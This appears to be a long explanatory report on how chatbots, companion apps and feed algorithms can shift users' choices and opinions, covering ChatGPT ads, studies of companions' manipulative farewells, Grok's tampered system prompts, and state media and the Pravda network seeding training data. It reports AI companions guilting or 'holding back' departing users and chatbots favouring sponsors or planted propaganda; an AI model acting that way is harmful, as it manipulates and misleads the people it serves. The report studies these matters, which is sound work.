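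ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Advertisements began reaching users across Europe on 24 August, when it was still unclear how regulators would treat them, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). By late October, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them. In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, OpenAI offers advertisers the chance to reach people as they "explore, compare and decide what to buy." The trade publication Search Engine Land reports that a question naming a brand such as Netflix sometimes brought up an advertisement for a direct competitor.

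OpenAI has already loosened some of its limits on advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, described a plan to test advertisements on logged-in adults and keep them away from topics such as health. By October, the company also showed them to people who weren't logged in, and the exclusion covered "personal health." In February it said it would show the most relevant advertiser first, but it now also considers how much each advertiser bids. It still promises that advertisements don't influence answers.

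Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compared OpenAI's harmless-looking ad launch with those of Google and Facebook, and pointed out that the company had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. According to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, OpenAI began testing "business-sponsored agents" with selected American advertisers in September. If such an agent argues for its sponsor's products, the closest comparison will be the book experiment, in which 55.5% of people who used the labelled chatbot chose a sponsored title.

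OpenAI has a financial reason to move in that direction. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google. The one advertiser whose price he knew had paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence about the whole market, but if the gap is typical, OpenAI will have to cut its prices or make its ads more effective. The obvious way to make them more effective is to let the model do the selling, as in the book experiment. Keeping answers independent therefore probably costs OpenAI money, and the cost will grow as advertising becomes a larger part of its income.

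### Who sees the advertisements

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, discusses who sees these advertisements. It draws on an audit the three carried out with Ro Encarnación. The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements, about one for every 35 conversations (Communicate Online, *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*).

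Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds by about 2%. If that holds across the whole income range, a difference of $50,000 lowers the odds by almost two-thirds. The researchers found no significant relationship with race but caution that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

The audit doesn't show what caused the income pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. The difference is probably larger among real users, because people with more money can more easily afford an ad-free plan.

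### Which promises outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can check whether advertisements are labelled and separate from the answer, and the researchers found that they were. Outsiders can also test whether advertisements appear on the excluded topics by asking about them. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports advertisements on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. That seems to conflict with the January wording, but it may be compatible with the newer one, since a question about health products in general needn't concern the user's own health. The figure also deserves some caution because SE Ranking sells search-marketing software.

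Outsiders can only partly check what chatbot companies do with users' data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined the data that 20 popular chatbots send to other companies. Fifteen sent the web addresses or identifiers of conversations to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable text from conversations to an analytics service. Researchers can find such leaks by recording the traffic from a web page, but this method misses data that a company sends from its own servers. Advertisers can confirm that the reports they receive contain only totals.

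The most important promise, that advertising won't influence answers, is also the hardest to verify. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product, because they can't see the training data or the tuning. SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of cases the advertiser was not among the sources cited in the answer. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can favour a company without citing it. In a better test, an advertiser would switch its campaign on and off at random while researchers asked the same questions from many accounts. Even this test would not detect a model that had learned to favour advertisers in general, or to steer conversations towards subjects that attract advertising.

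Businesses can also influence a chatbot's answers without advertising on it, even if those answers are independent of OpenAI's advertisers. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* describes consultants who help brands appear in chatbots' ordinary answers, which carry no "Sponsored" label, by rewriting websites in forms that the models are more likely to use. One French firm says it has 100 clients and 90 rules for rewriting sites this way.

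OpenAI also promises not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Outsiders can't check this without seeing how the company trains its models and judges its product experiments.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

Makers of AI companions have a more direct interest in how much time users spend on their apps, because they sell subscriptions and extras to attached users, and some also show advertisements. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In each of six popular apps, they had GPT-4o play the user 200 times, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye.

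In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, some hinted that they would miss something, and some described the companion physically holding them back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), produced no manipulative replies. One app is weak evidence that a company's purpose makes the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The audit couldn't establish whether the companies wanted the manipulative replies or whether the models had picked them up in training.

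To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with the neutral goodbye worded slightly differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

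| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

When the software hinted at one more thing, people stayed for about 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity, and there was no sign that enjoyment kept anyone there. Many were only being polite to the software, and in three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations reviewed, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

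An extra 82 seconds is a modest gain, and an app can try for it only when a user says goodbye. In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye. If the apps in the audit are similar, perhaps 4% to 9% of conversations contain a manipulative farewell. The share is probably higher among heavy users, who said goodbye more often.

The study didn't measure trust directly, but participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. Clinging and physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit, warn others and hold the company liable. The hint at one more thing, which worked best, had no detectable effect on any of these. A company that tracked both usage and complaints would therefore probably drop the crude tactics and keep the most effective one.

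### The case for the firms

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising income reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, or roughly a dollar per user per year. This income helps, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the cost of free use it covers without knowing what a free user costs. Free users can also turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation, so the advertisements pay for more generous use rather than for access itself. That is a fair exchange for people who understand it, although the audit suggests that poorer users will see more advertisements.

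Firms also say that recommendations help users. A chatbot can help someone with a vague idea find a product, and participants in the book experiment enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page. But they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about well-matched advertisements. ChatGPT's matching is still uneven, and SE Ranking judged about one advertisement in seven to be unrelated to the question. Recommendations can be useful without a sponsor, so firms would have to show that payment improves the advice. The sponsored flights at twice the price suggest that payment can make it worse.

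Reputation and competition punish abuse to some extent. Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* reports that Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertisements and mocked ChatGPT's in a Super Bowl commercial, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for them in Gemini. People also react when they learn that a product was sponsored. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

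But most of those who had kept their book still kept it after finding out, and they found out only because the researchers told them. Customers can't punish a firm for influence they don't notice. Promises can also change. Salvi and colleagues recall that the industry once called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In March, an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that advertisements had not affected the company's measures of consumer trust. OpenAI has an incentive to watch those measures closely, but they would look the same whether users had nothing to object to or had failed to notice something objectionable.

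## Can the owner of a chatbot or feed tilt public opinion?

The owner of a chatbot or feed can tilt public opinion, although the measured effects are modest. In the clearest case so far, the ranking algorithm of the social network X made some users' opinions more conservative over seven weeks in 2023. Unlike advertising, this kind of influence doesn't require anyone to pay for it. A company's choices about how its chatbot answers, or which posts its feed shows first, can shift opinion whether or not anyone there intends it.

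### The supplier's levers

A supplier can tilt what people read at five points, listed here in roughly the order in which they arise.

| Lever | What the supplier decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts the model learns from | Very little, because companies seldom publish the data |
| Tuning | Which answers earn high ratings | Sometimes the general principles, hardly ever the ratings |
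| System prompt | Standing instructions for every conversation | The text, if the company publishes it or a user gets the model to repeat it |
| Search and ranking | Which sources a chatbot consults, or which posts come first | The sources and posts shown, but not the ones passed over |
| Refusals | Which requests the model turns down | Each refusal, which anyone can count |

An outsider can detect a slant more easily than find its cause. She could ask a chatbot the same questions about two parties a thousand times and compare the answers, but she couldn't tell from the comparison whether a difference came from the data, the ratings or the prompt. Users also affect the answers they get. In *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, an essay written ahead of France's 2027 presidential election, Badouard (2026) mentions the wording of the question and the content of past conversations. Two voters can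 therefore get different answers about the same candidate even if nobody has slanted the chatbot.

Retraining a model takes weeks or months, while an employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and restore it before anyone records the change. Refusals are the easiest form of bias to spot, but a supplier can favour one side without them. Its model could argue well for one party and dully for the other, much as the chatbots in the book experiment played down the titles without a sponsor.

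### A slant nobody asked for

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift opinions without being told to. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, while others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher.

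The AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in emphasis. After each one, participants gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

The researchers call a slant "latent" if it comes from how the developer made the model. To compare latent slant with instructed slant, they also had GPT-4o adopt liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data and summarise the same events again.

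| Summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, told to be liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, told to be conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The default summaries moved readers by a tenth of a point, or 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The liberal instruction doubled the effect and moved readers of every political leaning. The conservative instruction reliably moved only people who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest this may be because the instruction conflicted with the model's own leaning.

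The latent effect is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no detectable effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. Small effects often disappear when researchers split a sample, but this result still needs to be replicated. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either. The experiment measured how much the opinions of GPT-4o's readers differed from those of Wikipedia's readers, which doesn't show which source was closer to a fair account.

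GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing when it summarised similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, without being told to play a historian. Other models may lean differently, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading one. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, raises the possibility that the effects compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Nobody has tested that with ordinary summaries. Kalla's eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, which is some evidence against compounding.

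People may still be better off reading the AI summaries, even though the summaries can also shift their politics slightly. In two experiments, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X, which Musk also controls. Three times in 2025, people noticed instructions or answers that suggested someone had tampered with how Grok handled politics.

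In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them. In July, as Shu and colleagues mention, Grok produced racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. xAI apologised and said that outdated code, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

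Somebody evidently wanted a political result in February and May, because the instructions concerned particular people or a particular topic. Outsiders don't know whether anyone senior asked for it. xAI did not name the employees, and only the company's account supports the claim that they acted alone. In July, by contrast, someone chose to loosen Grok's rules so it could be politically incorrect, but this did not amount to asking for antisemitism, and the company treated the posts as a failure.

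The incidents are good evidence that a few people can easily redirect a public chatbot, but they don't show that this persuades anyone, and a strange reply about South Africa may well have convinced nobody. They came to light partly because the results were so crude. If the chatbot had been instructed to describe one party a little more warmly, users would probably not have shared screenshots of its replies. Publishing prompts makes such an instruction harder to hide, if the published version is complete, but it doesn't reveal the training data or the tuning.

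### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers have studied feeds by measuring the opinions of people using the real service. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States, run in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while the chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

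Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people more conservative on current issues. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who weren't switched. Those who were switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. That is about a third of the effect of one openly persuasive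 conversation in Kalla's experiment, and more than three times the effect of his covert chatbot.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching it on. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

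The likely explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. The algorithm raised conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Liberal posts remained almost twice as common as conservative ones, but people new to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. Switching the algorithm off may therefore not undo its effect on someone who has used it for years.

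Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they see. They were also older and better educated, but adjusting for these and similar characteristics did not change the result. The effect seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

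None of this shows that Musk ordered the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the platform. The algorithm strongly favours popular posts. The median post in its feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. If conservative posts attracted more reactions, optimising for engagement could have produced the tilt without any political aim, and an owner who noticed and liked the result would only have had to leave the algorithm unchanged.

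### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) tested a more specific change. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

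The extension changed nothing for three days, then for a week it moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to others'. Participants then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Both effects are only just distinguishable from zero.

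Stanford University (2025) equates two points with about three years of change in the feelings of the American public. But the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness, which were larger while people were scrolling, were already undetectable by then.

Most users wouldn't notice if an owner made such a change, and it probably wouldn't reduce engagement much. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the time they spent there and how often they liked and shared posts didn't change significantly. The experiment was too small to rule out a minor loss of engagement. It added only around 11 hostile posts a day on average.

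### Why the Facebook experiments found so little

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known earlier tests on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, during the 2020 US election. In one test, consenting users received a chronological feed instead of the usual one. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, summarises the test in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

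*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, cutting it from about 54% to 36% of what they saw. The change had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. Meta employees helped to run the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

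These results conflict less with those from X than they first appear to. The chronological test on Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either. The test also changed several things at once. According to IDDP, Facebook users saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and such changes might partly offset one another. Stanford University reports that Piccardi's team considers chronological feeds a blunt instrument for this reason. The team's own extension moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility, which may be why it changed feelings that the other experiments did not.

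The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. Reordering a feed of mostly family news and hobbies has less opportunity to change users' political views.

Limited precision may explain some of the disagreement. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is also the size of the effect on X, but they could have missed a somewhat smaller one. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, so even a smaller effect could have mattered.

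All of these experiments also miss part of the possible effect of ranking, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else posts as before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents than a chronological feed did, and pointed out that ranking may also change what people write. If angry posts get more attention, politicians and activists have a reason to write more of them. People in the control group then read those posts too, so their influence doesn't show up fully as a difference between the two groups.

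### Who gains from persuasive models

Owners of chatbots can tilt public opinion through the arguments their models write for others to use, as well as through the models' own answers to users. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of AI against debaters and canvassers, describe two ways this could concentrate influence. Power could go to the deployers that can most easily obtain and use the best systems, probably large companies, campaigns and states. If every side had the same access, power would instead go to the suppliers, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

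Wealthy deployers would gain an advantage in persuasion only if the best models were hard to get or expensive to use well. It seems doubtful that they will be hard to get, since tuning a small, freely available model for persuasion made it much more persuasive. They are more likely to be expensive to use well, because reaching voters costs money, but the advantage would then come more from the deployers' reach than from their AI.

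The supplier's power depends on users having few good alternatives and not noticing or minding the tilt. In a referendum on taxing data centres, for example, both campaigns might rent the same model from a company that would have to pay the tax. The model might write vigorous messages against the tax and hedged ones in favour of it. The campaign for the tax could switch suppliers or run an open model on its own computers, but first it would have to realise that its opponents were getting better work. Voters who asked the company's chatbot to summarise the arguments would have even less reason to suspect a tilt. A government able to pressure the company could exploit the same weakness.

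Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents, who can already afford professionals. These groups would need to find people willing to talk, which is easiest for a group with a mailing list of sympathisers. In the petition experiments, sympathisers supplied most of the additional signatures.

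The same researchers think people might end up better informed, since AI systems supply so many facts. For that to happen, the facts have to be right and people have to be able to absorb them. In their study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

A liberal chatbot and a conservative one may not cancel each other out, as rival campaigns might, if one has a larger audience. Suppose one chatbot moves its users a point towards the liberal side and reaches half of all voters, while another moves its users a point the other way and reaches a fifth. The average voter would shift 0.3 points towards the liberal side. With equal audiences, the average would not change, but the two groups of users would move apart unless many people used both.

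The slants would also have to point in different directions. Companies that train on much of the same text and reward similar answers may well produce models that lean the same way, in which case a user who switched models would get much the same slant.

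## What do governments do with persuasion technology?

Some governments control what chatbots may tell their citizens, some run fake accounts in other countries, and nearly all openly urge people to stop smoking or get vaccinated. These practices are well documented, but there is much less evidence that the fake accounts change anyone's mind.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's July 2023 rules require generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, according to the law firm Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

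A technical standard from February 2024 turned these values into a test. A supplier needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a chatbot that refused all political questions would fail.

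In an audit from outside China, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. As expected, the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In 2025, a US government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's results.

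The state's control weakens once a supplier lets people download its model. In 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided. People in China who use the official app don't have that version.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models built by foreign companies that it has no power over. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced how this happens with China's state-controlled press. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public training dataset of web text, for passages matching state media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high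 as 24%.

Waight and colleagues then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional state media. After the model had trained on only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially those with similar scripts.

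That experiment shows cause and effect, but only for one fairly small and old model. The evidence on commercial models is less direct. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, commercial models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their makers trained them on similar text. The researchers also asked the models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who didn't know the purpose of each comparison, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

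State media may not explain all of this. The state may also influence the training data through fear. Ordinary people in an unfree country praise the government or keep their criticism to themselves, and their posts end up in the data too.

The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the co-authors, has since found that newer models complete the state-media phrases substantially more often. Newer models may memorise more of all their training data, so this doesn't show that their answers have become more favourable.

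The study didn't measure whether the answers persuade anyone. The experiment with GPT-4o's historical summaries suggests that any effect of a single answer would be small. But the method costs a government almost nothing, because it already pays for the newspapers. Independent newspapers that stop AI companies from copying their articles may unintentionally increase the state's share of the training data.

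### "Woke AI" and the US government as a customer

The United States has no comparable rules on what chatbots may say to the public, but its government is a large customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when people ask for facts and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

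The government reasons that Americans will increasingly rely on AI to learn about the world, and that a developer's social agenda can make the AI's answers less accurate. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not spend public money on ones that put ideology before accuracy. That is a reasonable position for a buyer. The order also lets a supplier keep an ideological slant if users can readily see it, so a company could comply by disclosing its system prompt.

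The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) explained how agencies should apply the order. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its testing, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it. It repeats the ban on ideological dogmas but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

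Critics object that the government gets to decide which ideas count as ideology. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested that the policy might reflect a wish to control what information AI tools provide, according to FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*. She said the government may choose what it buys but may not punish a publisher for ideas it dislikes. Kristian Stout, a policy researcher quoted in the same article, expects federal buying to put pressure on product design, especially at smaller firms that depend on government contracts. If a company sells the same model to everyone, a change made for a federal contract will also reach the public.

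Other critics think the government enforces its policy too weakly. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the policy for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for requiring agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her organisation and others told the government that Grok failed its neutrality test, citing the "white genocide" replies among other evidence, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Selective enforcement like this would make the first group's fear more plausible, because a vague rule is most useful to officials who can choose when to apply it.

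The policy has since narrowed for civilian agencies. The purchasing agency GSA adopted a contract clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks suppliers for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. The Defense Department kept the original principles. Its contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

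The American policy is far less restrictive than China's, because a company that declines the contract can still sell to everyone else. Nobody has shown whether the policy has changed the answers ordinary users get.

### Invented people

Governments that want to influence foreigners usually need to hide who is speaking. About 400 pages of leaked documents describe how the Beijing firm GoLaxy proposes to do this with AI. According to The Japan News' *Taiwan Alarmed by China’s AI-Driven Election Interference* (2026), the firm picks out people who influence opinion and studies their values, psychology and dialect. It then generates a persona they are likely to find sympathetic, which chats with them from a fake account. A national security institute at Vanderbilt University in the United States published the documents. GoLaxy denied a New York Times report about them.

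The firm seems to have collected a vast amount of data. Asianet Newsable's *Leaked Docs Reveal Beijing's Vast Surveillance of Taiwan's Politics* reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found files on thousands of politicians, academics and business people, as well as 23 million household records. Taiwan has about 23 million inhabitants. One weekly report before the 2024 elections covered more than 600,000 online interactions.

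The evidence that GoLaxy used its personas widely is much weaker. A partisan newsletter, justicemoms's *Beijing’s Bot Army Has Names, Addresses, and a Customer List*, cites Doublethink Lab for a screenshot listing 3,692 personas. But of the accounts named in the documents, only four were still online and one was active. The firm may have used others that have since disappeared, or it may have exaggerated. Some of the documents are sales pitches, and Cambridge Analytica also promised far more in its sales pitches than anyone has shown it delivered.

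AI companies can see some influence operations because the operators use their chatbots. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) reports that users also asked for slogans and cartoons against Trump's trade and technology policies. Dunya News' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) reports that the campaigns appeared to have little impact. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in linking opponents of data centres with Beijing, though it calls the underlying debate legitimate.

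An earlier operation, which OpenAI named "Uncle Spam", posed as Americans to write comments both for and against tariffs. Sakshi Post's *China’s use of AI in propaganda war triggers serious concerns* describes the operation's aim as polarisation. Commercial operators use the same methods. In 2025, Anthropic banned an operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas for clients and decide when each should comment on or like a post, though none of its content went viral.

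The best study of effects predates today's chatbots. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched Americans' Twitter feeds during the 2016 election with their answers to repeated surveys. One per cent of users, most of them strongly Republican, accounted for 70% of exposure to Russia's fake accounts. The researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

That result and the companies' reports both suggest that fake accounts struggle to reach people who might change their minds. AI makes it cheaper to write posts for these accounts, but they still need followers. However, an AI company sees only the operations that use its own models, so it would miss a government running an open model on its own computers. The operations that nobody catches may also be the more competent ones.

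### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network may be intended for chatbots more than for human readers. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, though few of them have many visitors. By one estimate, they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers suspect that the network's operators want AI companies to train models on these articles, or chatbots to find them in web searches. Publishing material for this purpose is known as "LLM grooming".

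Two audits produced different estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers from four chatbots. They found that 5% repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, sometimes to debunk its claims.

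The difference probably comes mostly from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted and asked about each in three ways, one of which involved posing as someone who wanted to spread the claim. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered, and concluded that this gap in coverage explains the citations better than successful grooming does.

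If they are right, publishing a reliable article on a neglected subject would help more than banning another list of websites. The two explanations are compatible, because anyone trying to groom chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Neither audit measured whether the chatbots' answers changed what people believe.

### Persuasion in the open

Governments also persuade people openly. In 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran advertisements in which former smokers showed their amputations and the holes in their throats. Researchers estimated that the campaign led 1.6 million more smokers to try to quit and at least 100,000 to succeed. They compared surveys from before and after the campaign without a control group, so other causes may have contributed to the increase.

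The advertisements were frightening but probably not manipulative under the main definitions of manipulation. They named the agency behind them, and the injuries were real. On Noggle's account, fear that fits the danger is not a fault. Smokers could also look up the evidence and ignore the advice.

In 2024, Reuters revealed that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine. Filipinos who read the posts thought they came from other Filipinos, so they couldn't take the military's motive into account. American voters couldn't object to the campaign because they didn't know about it.

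Identifying the source is therefore necessary, but not enough to make persuasion legitimate. China's chatbot rules are public too. The smoking campaign was also truthful, critics could attack it, and politicians could stop its funding. A health ministry's chatbot could meet the same conditions if it said whom it worked for and the ministry published the chatbot's instructions and results. It would fail them if the government silenced doctors who disagreed.

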